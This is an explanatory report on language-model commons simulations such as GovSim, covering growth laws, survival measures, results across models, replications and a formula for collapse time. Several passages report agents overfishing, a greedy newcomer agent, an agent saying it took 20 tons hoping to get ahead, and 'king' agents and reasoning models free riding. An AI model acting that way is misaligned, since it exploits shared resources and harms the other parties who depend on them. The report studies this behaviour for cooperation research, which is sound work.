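# Resource growth, run length and collapse in language-model commons simulations

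## What is a commons, and how does a shared stock grow back?

A commons, or common-pool resource, is a resource that many people can use, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. The usual example is a large lake with fish in it. Fencing it off would cost too much, so anyone with a boat can fish there, and each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, separated the resource system, which is a stock, from the units people take out of it, which are a flow. In the lake, the fish population is the stock and the monthly catch is the flow. Her examples included groundwater basins, grazing land and shared mainframe computers. A renewable stock lasts as long as people on average take no more than grows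 back.

Since 2024, researchers have built simulated commons in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, act as fishermen sharing a lake. In each round, every model decides how much to harvest, a program subtracts the total from the stock, and the stock grows back before the next round. Many groups of models empty the lake within a few rounds. Whether they do depends on the models' choices and on the experimenter's settings: how fast the fish breed, how many rounds the run lasts, and how soon the models see the effect of their harvests.

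### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

The ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay in *Science*, "The Tragedy of the Commons", gives the classic argument that a commons will be ruined. In his example, a pasture is open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while the damage from overgrazing comes later and falls on every herder. So each keeps adding animals, and the pasture fails. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of the same book, set this out as a game between two herders. If each grazes half the animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If both graze as many animals as they profitably can, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns more by overgrazing, whether the other holds back (11 instead of 10) or overgrazes (0 instead of −1), so both overgraze and earn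 nothing.

Ostrom accepted that arithmetic but objected to the assumption that the rules of the game stay fixed. Prisoners in separate cells cannot change the terms that a district attorney sets, but many herders and fishermen can meet, agree on limits and watch one another. She pointed to communities that had governed shared resources this way over long periods. In *Tragedy of the commons* (2008), she wrote that Hardin saw users as trapped largely because he did not envision that they could organize themselves. Hardin had already conceded part of this in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), where he wrote that the most serious mistake in his essay was leaving out the word "unmanaged". But he still recognized only two kinds of managed commons, socialism and private enterprise, and Ostrom's cases resembled neither.

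Whether members can change the rules, and do so in time, has to be established for each group. Ostrom expected users to learn by trial and error, with some disasters along the way, but a stock that a group can exhaust in a single round allows only one trial.

### What an agent is in these simulations

A language model takes in text and returns text. It carries nothing over from one call to the next unless a program supplies it again. In this setting, an agent is a model plus a program that sends the model a written description of the situation each round and reads a harvest from the reply.

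*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation whose fishery is one example of a simulated commons. One agent's prompt begins by assigning the model the role of John, who fishes a lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. It describes the lake's capacity, how the fish reproduce, and John's goal of optimizing his income over many months. It then gives a place, a date and a list of "key memories", which are dated sentences with facts such as the number of tons in the lake before anyone fishes. The prompt ends with a question about how many tons, from 0 to 100, John would catch this month. The model reasons in writing and puts its number after the word "Answer:". All five agents choose at once, without seeing the others' choices.

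The agents then hold a group chat. A mayor reads out what each fisherman caught, and the program asks the model, for one agent at a time, what that agent would say next and who should speak after it. After the chat, the model writes notes for each agent on anything worth remembering. The program can include these notes in later prompts, and without them a promise to fish less would not carry over to the next month.

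Other designs give the agents less information. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents share an energy reserve without messages or memory of earlier rounds. Each agent received the round number, its own supply, demand and battery charge, and the current state of the reserve. It returned a short structured record of how much energy to store, contribute, draw and do without. Past decisions showed up only in the reserve and battery levels. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did not tell their agents how actions translate into payoffs, so the agents had to work this out from results. But the group could propose a rule in plain language each round and vote on it.

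These differences affect how to interpret a failure. A GovSim group that empties its lake had the chance to bargain but did not use it well enough. By design, the agents sharing the energy reserve had no way to make an agreement, which makes their situation close to that of Hardin's herders.

### Two growth laws

The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) pointed out that the tragedy of the commons rests on assumptions about the resource as well as its users. In a simulation, the experimenter determines much of the resource's behavior with one equation. Let S be the stock, H the group's total harvest in a round, and K the carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can hold. In the examples below, K is 100 tons.

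GovSim uses capped multiplication. Whatever the harvest leaves behind multiplies by a growth factor g, up to the limit K:

next stock = min(K, g × (S − H))

In GovSim, g is 2. If the group takes 50 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 double to 100 and the lake is full again. If it takes 60, the remaining 40 double to only 80. If it takes 30, the remaining 70 would double to 140, but the lake can hold only 100, so 40 tons of possible growth are lost.

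The sustainable yield is the largest harvest that leaves the next round's stock no smaller than this round's. Piatti and colleagues define it for any growth factor g as the largest H for which g(S − H) ≥ S, which gives H = S(1 − 1/g). At g = 2 that is half the stock, such as 50 tons out of 100 or 10 out of 20. The yield is proportional to the stock, so it is highest when the lake is full, at K. This maximum sustainable yield is the largest harvest that a group can repeat forever. It equals K(1 − 1/g), which is 50 tons at g = 2, about 33 at g = 1.5 and about 9 at g = 1.1.

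The logistic law replaces the hard limit with a gradual one. The growth in a round is

growth = rS(1 − S/K)

where r is the growth rate. When the stock is small, S/K is close to zero and growth is close to rS, so the stock expands almost exponentially, as Li, Liu and Tu (2026) explain in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*. As the stock nears K, limited food and space drive the term in brackets towards zero. A nearly empty lake grows little because it holds few fish to breed, and a full lake does not grow at all. Plotted against S, growth is a parabola that touches zero at S = 0 and at S = K, so its peak lies midway, at K/2. Putting K/2 into the formula gives r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. With K = 100 and r = 1, the maximum sustainable yield is 25 tons.

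The table uses r = 1 because at that rate a very small stock roughly doubles each round under either law. The stock is the amount present when growth begins.

| Stock when growth begins (tons) | Growth, capped doubling (g = 2) | Growth, logistic law (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns peak when 50 tons are left in the lake. This is consistent with capped doubling yielding most from a full lake, because the 50 tons grow to 100 before the fishermen arrive and take half. Under the logistic law, 50 tons grow to 75, the fishermen take 25, and the lake never fills. The two peaks coincide only because g = 2. At g = 1.5, the best stock to leave behind is about 67 tons, which again grows to 100, while the logistic peak stays at K/2 whatever r is.

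The order of growth and harvest affects the stock level the agents see when a round starts. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulation, the reserve grows during the day and the agents draw on it at night, so a round at the best level starts with a half-full reserve. Gupta and colleagues, like GovSim, apply growth to what remains after the harvest. With r = 1 and K = 100, their agents would see 75 tons rather than 50 at the start of an equally productive round.

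The choice of growth law also changes how much users can safely take. If five fishermen each want 10 tons a month, capped doubling can supply the total of 50 tons indefinitely. The logistic lake in the table can replace only half of that, although its fish breed just as fast when they are scarce. If g = 1 + r, so that very small stocks grow at the same rate under both laws, the maximum sustainable yield under capped multiplication is 4/(1 + r) times the logistic one. That is twice as large at r = 1 and about 3.6 times as large at r = 0.1, so the gap is wider for slower-growing stocks. Switching from capped multiplication to logistic growth without reducing demand could therefore make a sustainable fishery collapse, even with the same agents.

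### The time scale 1/r, and how long a round is

Since r is growth per round, 1/r is a number of rounds, and it measures how quickly the stock responds. Left alone, a small logistic stock grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 1/r rounds and doubles in about 0.7/r. In the smooth version of the law, where growth runs continuously, a lake of 100 tons' capacity needs ln(9)/r rounds, or about 2.2/r, to recover from 10 tons to 50. At r = 1 that is a little over two rounds. At r = 0.1 it is 22, and a group that stopped fishing altogether at 10 tons would have only about 27 tons in the lake after 12 rounds. (Simulations grow the stock in steps, and the smooth version is a good guide only while r is small. Above r = 1 a stepwise logistic stock can jump past K unless the program caps it.)

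For capped multiplication, ln(g) takes the place of r until the stock reaches the cap. At g = 2 the time scale is 1/ln(2), or about 1.4 rounds, so GovSim's 12-month run lasts about eight time scales. The energy reserve runs for 24 rounds with r between 0.611 and 0.917 in its main conditions, or about 15 to 22 time scales.

A round does not represent a fixed length of real time. It is a month in GovSim and a day and a night in the energy reserve. Calling GovSim's month a year would not change any number in the growth law. The names also don't make the stocks realistic, since a fish population that doubled every month without a limit would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

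How much a group can sustainably harvest each round depends on the stock's growth rate per round, r. Suppose a stock with K = 100 tons has a growth rate of 0.6 per year. If a round represents a year, r is 0.6 and the group can take 15 tons a round. If a round represents a month, r is 0.05 and the group can take 1.25 tons a round, which is still 15 tons a year. If an experimenter shortens the round from a year to a month and agents still want the same harvest per round, the pressure on the stock is twelve times as high. But shorter rounds also help agents who talk once a round, because they meet twelve times a year instead of once and the stock changes far less between meetings.

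### Collapse, survival time and survival rate

A stock collapses when it falls below the level at which the simulation ends or growth stops. In GovSim that level is 5 tons, and below it nobody can catch anything more. The experimenter adds this threshold as a separate rule, since neither growth law contains one. Under plain capped doubling, 4 tons would grow back to a full lake in five months if nobody fished. Changing the threshold would therefore change the recorded date of collapse.

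Piatti and colleagues define survival time as the number of months the stock stays above the threshold, and survival rate as the share of runs that last all 12 months. If three of five runs reach month 12 and the other two end at months 2 and 4, the survival rate is 60% and the mean survival time is 8.4 months. Both figures depend on the run length, because a lake that would have failed in month 13 counts as a survivor. A group that catches nothing also gets perfect scores on both measures, so Piatti and colleagues also report efficiency, which compares the total catch with the most the lake could have supplied, 50 tons a month for 12 months.

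Studies can use the same name for different measures. Gupta and colleagues also report survival time, but their agents must consume a fixed amount each round, and the count stops when the stock reaches its threshold or the first agent starves. A short survival time in their simulation can therefore result from fishing too little while plenty of fish remain in the lake. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure depletion by how far below half its capacity the reserve closes each night, on average, so a run can score badly while the reserve is still well above empty.

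## What did GovSim find, and does the result still hold?

Each month in GovSim, the five agents harvest and then talk, and the remaining fish then double. If the agents request more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish ton by ton to randomly chosen agents until none are left.

The agents harvest before they talk, so in month 1 they know the rules and the size of the stock but not one another's plans. They can sustainably catch 10 tons each from the full lake. If each takes 20, they empty the lake before anyone has spoken, and a single agent that requests 100 tons while the others request little can nearly empty it alone. The rules in the prompt include a helpful example, in which five fishermen catch 30 tons from a lake of 90 and the lake refills completely. But the agents can agree on a limit only if there are still fish after month 1. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026)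 adapts GovSim's fishery and removes this obstacle by starting with a round in which agents can send messages but cannot fish.

### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had released by the spring of 2024. One model played all five agents in a run, and each model had five runs in each of three scenarios: a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. For eleven models, the average run lasted less than two months. Seven of those, including Claude-3 Haiku and both sizes of Llama-3, never got past the first harvest. Their agents finished with an average of 20 tons each, so the five agents together took all 100 tons of fish in the lake.

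GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3% and a mean survival time of 9.3 months. The table lists the survival rate, then the mean survival time in months, for the five models that lasted longest.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 12.0 | 20%, 6.6 | 40%, 9.2 | 53.3%, 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60%, 9.6 | 80%, 10.2 | 0%, 1.0 | 46.7%, 6.9 |
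| GPT-4-turbo | 100%, 12.0 | 0%, 2.0 | 20%, 5.8 | 40.0%, 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 40%, 6.6 | 0%, 3.2 | 20%, 3.6 | 20.0%, 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 20%, 5.2 | 0%, 1.8 | 0%, 4.6 | 6.7%, 3.9 |

The 53.3% is GPT-4o's 8 successful runs out of 15, five of them in the fishery. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4-turbo ever failed there, so quoting the overall figure as the result for "the fishing game" understates how well the best 2024 models did at it. Each agent could catch 120 tons over 12 months without shrinking the stock. GPT-4-turbo's agents averaged 109 tons and GPT-4o's averaged 71, so GPT-4o preserved its stock partly by fishing well below the limit.

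### One growth law, several stories

In the pasture scenario, shepherds decide how many flocks to bring to a shared field. Each flock eats one hectare of grass, and the remaining grass doubles each month up to 100 hectares. In the pollution scenario, each pallet of widgets a factory makes pollutes 1% of a river, and the unpolluted share doubles. Both scenarios use the same growth factor, carrying capacity, collapse threshold, number of agents and run length as the fishery.

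All three GovSim scenarios use the same growth law, with a growth factor of 2, yet GPT-4-turbo kept the lake for 12 months in every run and lost the pasture in month 2 in every run. The results differed because the agents took different amounts when the same problem came in different words. Comparing the scenarios therefore cannot show what would happen if the stock grew faster or slower.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the others involve two, such as sheep and grass. Their tests of single decisions outside the simulation partly fit this explanation. GPT-4o chose a sustainable amount 53% of the time in the fishery, 27% in the pasture and 9% in the pollution scenario. But in the full simulation, GPT-4o lasted longer in the pollution scenario than in the pasture, and Claude-3 Opus did better in the pasture than in the fishery.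 With five runs per scenario, one run changes the survival rate by 20 percentage points, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence.

A later variant changed the results much more. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) put the agents in a shared house where trash piles up and somebody has to clear it. They kept the fishery's mathematical structure, but the shared stock is now harmful and removing it takes effort. Of eight models that had failed in their fishery, five kept the house livable for all 12 months in every run, including GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied its lake in month 1 every time. Curvo and colleagues point to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and note that some agents discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. Ordinary associations in language may be enough to explain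 the result, because they link fishing for income with taking more and household trash with doing one's share.

### Why groups overfished

To find out why groups failed, Piatti and colleagues tested the models outside the simulation on four types of short problem, with 150 of each. In one type, the model had to predict next month's stock if everyone caught a given amount. In another, a single agent with no group to talk to answered the usual harvest question, and any answer up to the sustainable level counted as correct. In the other two, the model had to give the largest sustainable catch per fisherman. It was told to assume equal catches in one of these and had to make that assumption itself in the other.

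On the harvest question, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. Scores on this question predicted survival time better than scores on the other three tests, with an R² of 0.92 compared with 0.69, 0.76 and 0.82. (R² measures how well a straight line through the scores predicts survival times, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

The 0.92 fit is less informative than it looks because the harvest question is almost the same prompt that agents receive in month 1. A model that overfishes in the test will usually overfish in the simulation too. The fit confirms that the first harvest determines the outcome of many runs, but it does not explain why the models took so much.

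In a second experiment, Piatti and colleagues used universalization, an idea from moral psychology in which people ask, before acting, what would happen if everybody did the same. They added one sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. Across models and scenarios, the sentence lengthened survival by an average of 4 months. The table shows the fishery results alongside those from two of the short tests.

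| Model | Finds the largest sustainable catch, told to assume equal catches | Chooses a sustainable harvest | Survival time, standard prompt | Survival time, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 53% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 94% | 45% | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 9% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |

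Llama-3-70B calculated the sustainable catch correctly every time it was asked to, but almost never used that number when asked how much it would fish. Claude-3 Haiku usually could not calculate the number. Adding the sentence lengthened both models' runs from 1 month to 12, apparently because it supplied the answer Haiku lacked and prompted Llama-3-70B to do a calculation it could already do. In the pasture, however, Llama-3-70B still lost the entire resource in month 1 with the sentence in its memory.

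The sentence contains both a moral idea and a number. A later replication, *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that the prompt helps but traced most of the gain to the number. Prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that older models gain a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones cope better when the limit is only implied. The four extra months are therefore weak evidence that moral reasoning makes agents cooperate.

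### What talking added

Piatti and colleagues also tested the agents without conversation, using the four models with survival rates above 10%. They measured over-usage, the share of harvest decisions above the sustainable level. Averaged over the four models and three scenarios, over-usage was about 24% with conversation and 45% without. They report that agents overused the resource by 22% more without conversation, but the 22 is a difference in percentage points.

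Survival time changed much less. Groups without conversation lasted about one month less on average, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). In the fishery, no model did worse without conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted 12 months either way, while Claude-3 Opus rose from 9.6 months to 10.5 and Qwen-110B from 6.6 to 10.2. Conversation seems to have mattered more where the problem was harder. In the pollution scenario, GPT-4o's survival time fell from 9.2 months to 2.4 when the agents could not talk.

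The two measures can diverge because over-usage counts individual decisions, while the lake's recovery depends only on the total catch. If one agent takes 14 tons and the other four take 8 each, one decision in five counts as over-usage, but the group has taken 46 tons and the lake refills. Without conversation, GPT-4o's fishermen overused in 32% of their decisions, yet the lake never collapsed. With conversation, they overused in under 1%. In that scenario, talking made the catches more even but didn't change whether the group survived.

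Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify what agents wrote when they talked. Just over half was negotiation, nearly all the rest was information, and only about 1% was excuses or punishment. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Agents that had overfished tended to avoid the subject instead of bargaining for a larger share.

The last of the 2024 experiments tested whether such an understanding would hold after a newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined that had seen none of their earlier exchanges. The newcomer was prompted to care only about money and not about whether fish remained. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the mean survival time from 9.3 months to 6.6. In some runs the newcomer took a large first harvest, then cut back after the others objected.

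That drop in the survival rate amounts to three runs out of 15. All five fishery groups survived the newcomer, and none of the pasture or pollution groups did. The pollution groups lasted only 3.4 months on average, so at least one of them must have collapsed before the newcomer arrived in month 4. The experiment gives some evidence that a greedy member can make a fragile arrangement collapse, but the fishery results show that a group can also survive one.

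### The replications

Three teams have since rerun GovSim. Curvo and colleagues had only about 70 hours of computing time, so they tested only the fishery, with three runs for each setup. The models from the 2024 study passed or failed as they had before. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted 12 months, and GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models lasted one or two. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, survived every run and caught 119.4 of the possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the universalization sentence and 12 with it. Translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o-mini lasted one.

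van Erven and colleagues likewise reproduced the pattern that larger models last longer. They then added models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, and found that these outperformed general-purpose models of similar size, at a higher computing cost.

GovSim's claim that only the largest models succeed has not held up. Silverio and colleagues found several recent small models that did well. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has about 14 billion parameters and was trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It sustained the resource, whereas in 2024 Llama-3-70B, a model five times its size, emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Size predicted skill fairly well among the models of early 2024, but better training has since weakened the link.

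Curvo and colleagues attribute the one- and two-month collapses mainly to the first harvest, which happens before the agents can communicate. They also put different models in the same group, which shows what happens when only some members overfish at the start.

| Group of five | Survival rate | Mean survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 |
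| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.3 |

In one published conversation, after a GPT-4o-mini agent catches 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposes a limit of 10, and the GPT-4o-mini agent accepts it for the next month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, enough fish remained for this correction to work. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish were usually gone before those agents could hear the proposal. The number of good and bad members does not fully explain the outcomes, however. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents never failed, but four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent depleted the lake in every run (second row).

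### Newer models

Researchers still use the 12-month fishery, but most of the 2026 studies change part of the setup. *Social Priors* (2026) keeps the standard rules but alters the models, training some to be prosocial and others antisocial. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents write laws and requires each to catch a minimum every round. None of the 2026 studies described here tests one of that year's largest models on the original game with its original prompt, so we can only infer how those models would do.

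*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) provides the nearest substitute. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and each may take at most $30 at a time. The pool doubles each round, up to a limit of $120. When all four agents had equal power, groups of GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B survived all five runs. Groups of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, survived 40% of theirs.

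That looks like a large advance on 2024, but Borah's payoffs make restraint easier. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point. Leaving it in the pool earns the group 3 points, which the four agents split, so each gets 0.75. Restraint therefore loses an agent only a quarter of a point that round, whereas in GovSim a fish left in the lake earns nothing until a later month. This difference could matter a lot, since GPT-4o-mini survived every run of Borah's game but never got past month 1 in Curvo and colleagues' fishery. GPT-5's success in Borah's game is encouraging, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would do in a harder game like GovSim.

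Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's growth law, threshold and 12-month limit but added statements about how the agents regard one another, on a scale from −1 for hostility to 1 for affection. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and combined GovSim's measures into a score out of 100. In groups of three, GPT-4.1 scored 81 points higher when all the relations were friendly than when all were hostile. This is nearly the largest difference possible, because under their formula a group that harvests perfectly for 12 months scores about 83 points more than one that splits the whole lake in month 1.

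Describing the agents' relations as friendly did not always produce a higher score than leaving their relations out of the prompt. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 stayed close to the score it had without any such description. Llama-3.3-70B gained as much as 41 points in one arrangement, so its score without a description was at most 59. At least one fairly recent model was therefore still far from solving the five-agent fishery unaided. Even telling agents that they felt neutral towards one another usually lowered the score, as it did in 11 of 12 comparisons in groups of three. A GovSim survival rate applies to a particular model and prompt, and a small change to the prompt can change it substantially.

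### Failed reasoning or failed cooperation?

Agents might empty their lake at the first chance because they did not work out what their harvest would do, or because they understood it but could not trust one another, or themselves, to hold back.

Piatti and colleagues favor the first explanation, that the agents failed because they could not simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions on the group. Some of their own figures support this more strongly than the correlations do. In the fishery, every Llama-2-70B agent in every run ended with exactly 20 tons. If each agent had tried to grab as much as possible, the random hand-out would have left them with uneven catches, so the exact 20 each means that every agent asked for an equal share. Their mistake was to share out the whole stock instead of only the yield.

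Emptying the lake in month 1 is also a poor selfish strategy, at least if the others hold back. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each. A fifth that takes everything else gets 60 tons once and kills the lake. If it took 10 tons a month instead, it would get 120 over the run. The universalization result is also consistent with agents overfishing because they don't understand the consequences. The added sentence changes nobody's payoff and provides no way to punish cheating, so it should have little effect on an agent that understands the consequences and prefers to overfish anyway.

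But a selfish agent's best choice depends on what it expects from the rest. If it thinks the other four will empty the lake, restraint gains it nothing, and a larger request will probably win it more fish in the scramble. The universalization sentence might work by easing exactly this worry, since it gives all five agents the same number to aim at before they can talk. On this account the number does the job of an agreement. And when the GPT-4o-mini agent in Curvo and colleagues' mixed group explained its 20 tons, it wrote that it had hoped to get ahead, which is a motive and not a miscalculation. (Language models often produce plausible explanations after the fact, so this is weak evidence.)

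Better evidence for failed cooperation comes from experiments that keep the model and the resource fixed and change the relations between agents. Shen and colleagues' hostile groups are one case, though a model told that it resents its neighbors may simply be playing the part. Borah's unequal games avoid that problem. They let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much of the remaining pool as it liked. GPT-5 groups, which had survived every run as equals, survived none with a king and lasted 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-5 could still work out a sustainable harvest, so the collapses came from the king's added power.

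Better reasoning may not help with that kind of failure, and could make it worse. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied public goods games, where members pay into a common fund and share the proceeds equally whether or not they paid. Agents could choose to join a group in which members punish free riders. Conventional models mostly joined, while most reasoning models stayed out, contributed less and earned less. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games, one of them a 20-round commons without communication. It then simulated users who copy whichever strategies earn most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff fell. These results appear to conflict with van Erven and colleagues'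 finding that reasoning models do better in GovSim, but the games have different incentives. Thinking ahead gives an agent a selfish reason to preserve the lake in GovSim, but a selfish reason to free ride in a public goods game.

The cooperation reading does not easily explain groups that succeed without talking. GPT-4o sustained the lake for 12 months with no conversation. *Theory of Scene* (2026) prompts each agent to work out how its role and task relate to the others'. In one of its examples, all five agents take exactly 10 tons in month 1 although nobody has proposed it. Agents evidently can reach the sustainable harvest separately if each calculates it and assumes the others will too. A lake with only one fisherman would test this directly, because mistrust could not explain a collapse there.

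The month in which a group fails also helps explain why it failed. For the older models that took everything at the first harvest, failed reasoning is the better explanation, because a single number was so often enough to prevent it. Failed reasoning explains less about groups that talked and then failed, and GPT-4-turbo's shepherds are the clearest example. Their total harvest implies that they used more than 80 of the 100 hectares in month 1, which left less than 40 after the grass grew back. They had seen the damage and had a chance to discuss it, but in every run they stripped the pasture the following month.

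## How long does an overharvested stock take to collapse?

A group that takes only slightly too much lasts longer than GPT-4-turbo's shepherds did. If its harvest stays constant, you can calculate the round in which the stock runs out.

Suppose five fishermen each take 11 tons a month from a full GovSim lake, where the sustainable catch is 10.

| Month | Stock at the start (tons) | Harvest | Left in the lake | After doubling |
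|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 (all that remains) | 0 | 0 |

The group takes 5 tons too many each month and empties the lake in the fourth. After one month the lake is 10 tons short of full, because the 5 extra tons would have doubled. Those 10 tons would have doubled too, so in month 2 their absence leaves the lake 20 tons short, and the second month's excess adds another 10. The shortfall compounds at the stock's growth rate, rising from 10 tons to 30 and then to 70 by the end of the third month.

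### The formula

Let e be the fraction by which the group exceeds the sustainable yield of a full lake, so that e is 0.1 for a 10% overharvest. The harvest each round is then (1 + e) × 100(1 − 1/g). Putting this into the growth law shows that each round multiplies the existing shortfall by g and adds 100e(g − 1) tons to it. Starting from no shortfall, after t rounds the lake is 100e(gᵗ − 1) tons short of full, which leaves

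stock after t rounds = 100(1 + e) − 100e × gᵗ

This reaches zero when gᵗ equals (1 + e)/e, or

t = ln((1 + e)/e) / ln(g)

For the fishermen above, t is ln(11)/ln(2), or about 3.5. The lake still holds fish after three rounds but cannot supply the fourth harvest in full. The table gives t for other lakes. Its last column gives the largest constant overharvest that leaves some fish after 12 rounds, 1/(g¹² − 1).

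| Growth factor g | Sustainable yield of a full lake (tons) | 10% too much | 50% too much | 100% too much | Largest overharvest that lasts 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 16.7 | 13.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 1.1 | 9.1 | 25.2 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 47% |
| 1.05 | 4.8 | 49.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 | 126% |

A lake overharvested by 10% always collapses after 2.4 times the time scale 1/ln(g), so it lasts about 14 times as long at g = 1.05 as at g = 2. Reducing the overharvest delays collapse by less than one might expect, because the time to collapse depends on the logarithm of e. Halving a small excess adds roughly one doubling time, which is one month in GovSim.

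Constant overharvesting empties a GovSim lake by month 6. Agents catch whole tons, so the smallest excessive harvest is 51 tons a month in total. At that rate, the stock starts each month at 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38 tons, and the sixth harvest takes everything left. If a lake fails in month 9, the group's harvest must have changed along the way.

### Survival because the run was short

At g = 1.05, the sustainable yield of a full lake is about 4.8 tons a round. A group that takes twice that still has about 20 tons after 12 rounds, so it would count as a survivor in a 12-round test, but it empties the lake in round 15. In GovSim's own lake, a group that takes twice the sustainable yield takes all 100 tons in month 1.

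GovSim's efficiency score would not show the problem either, because Piatti and colleagues subtract points only for catching too little. Over 12 rounds this group would catch about 114 tons against a sustainable total of 57, so it would score 100% for both efficiency and survival. Their over-usage measure would show the excess, as would the final stock, which is a fifth of what the group started with.

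A simulation without language models shows a similar pattern on a longer timescale. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) simulates simple agents that harvest, grow and multiply for up to 1,000 steps. When all the agents drew on one global resource, the population died out in every run, at step 123 on average with a standard deviation of 9.9. When the resource was local, so that overharvesters ruined mainly their own surroundings, the population survived to step 1,000 in 98% of runs. A 100-step experiment would have missed most of this difference, because nearly all the populations sharing a global resource would still have been alive when it ended. These results don't test the formula, since the total harvest in this model rises as the population grows.

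### Fixed harvests and scaled harvests

The table of collapse times uses the same percentage of overharvest for every lake. A group that takes 10% more than the sustainable yield takes 55 tons at g = 2 but only 5.2 tons at g = 1.05. Scaling the harvest to yield makes slow-growing lakes last longer, because their users take far less from them.

Users may instead want the same number of tons however fast the fish breed. Suppose a group has settled on 50 tons a month, which it could take indefinitely at g = 2, and keeps taking 50 after g falls to 1.5. The stock falls from 100 tons to 75 to 37.5, and the group catches the last of the fish in the third round.

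A fixed harvest of 20 tons a round, or 4 tons for each of five fishermen, shows the effect over a wider range. The demand-to-yield ratio in the table is the amount the users want per round divided by the maximum sustainable yield. It equals 1 + e when the users get the full amount.

| Growth factor g | Demand-to-yield ratio | Rounds until a full lake is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | never |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | never |
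| 1.2 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 1.05 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 (no growth) | no yield | 5.0 |

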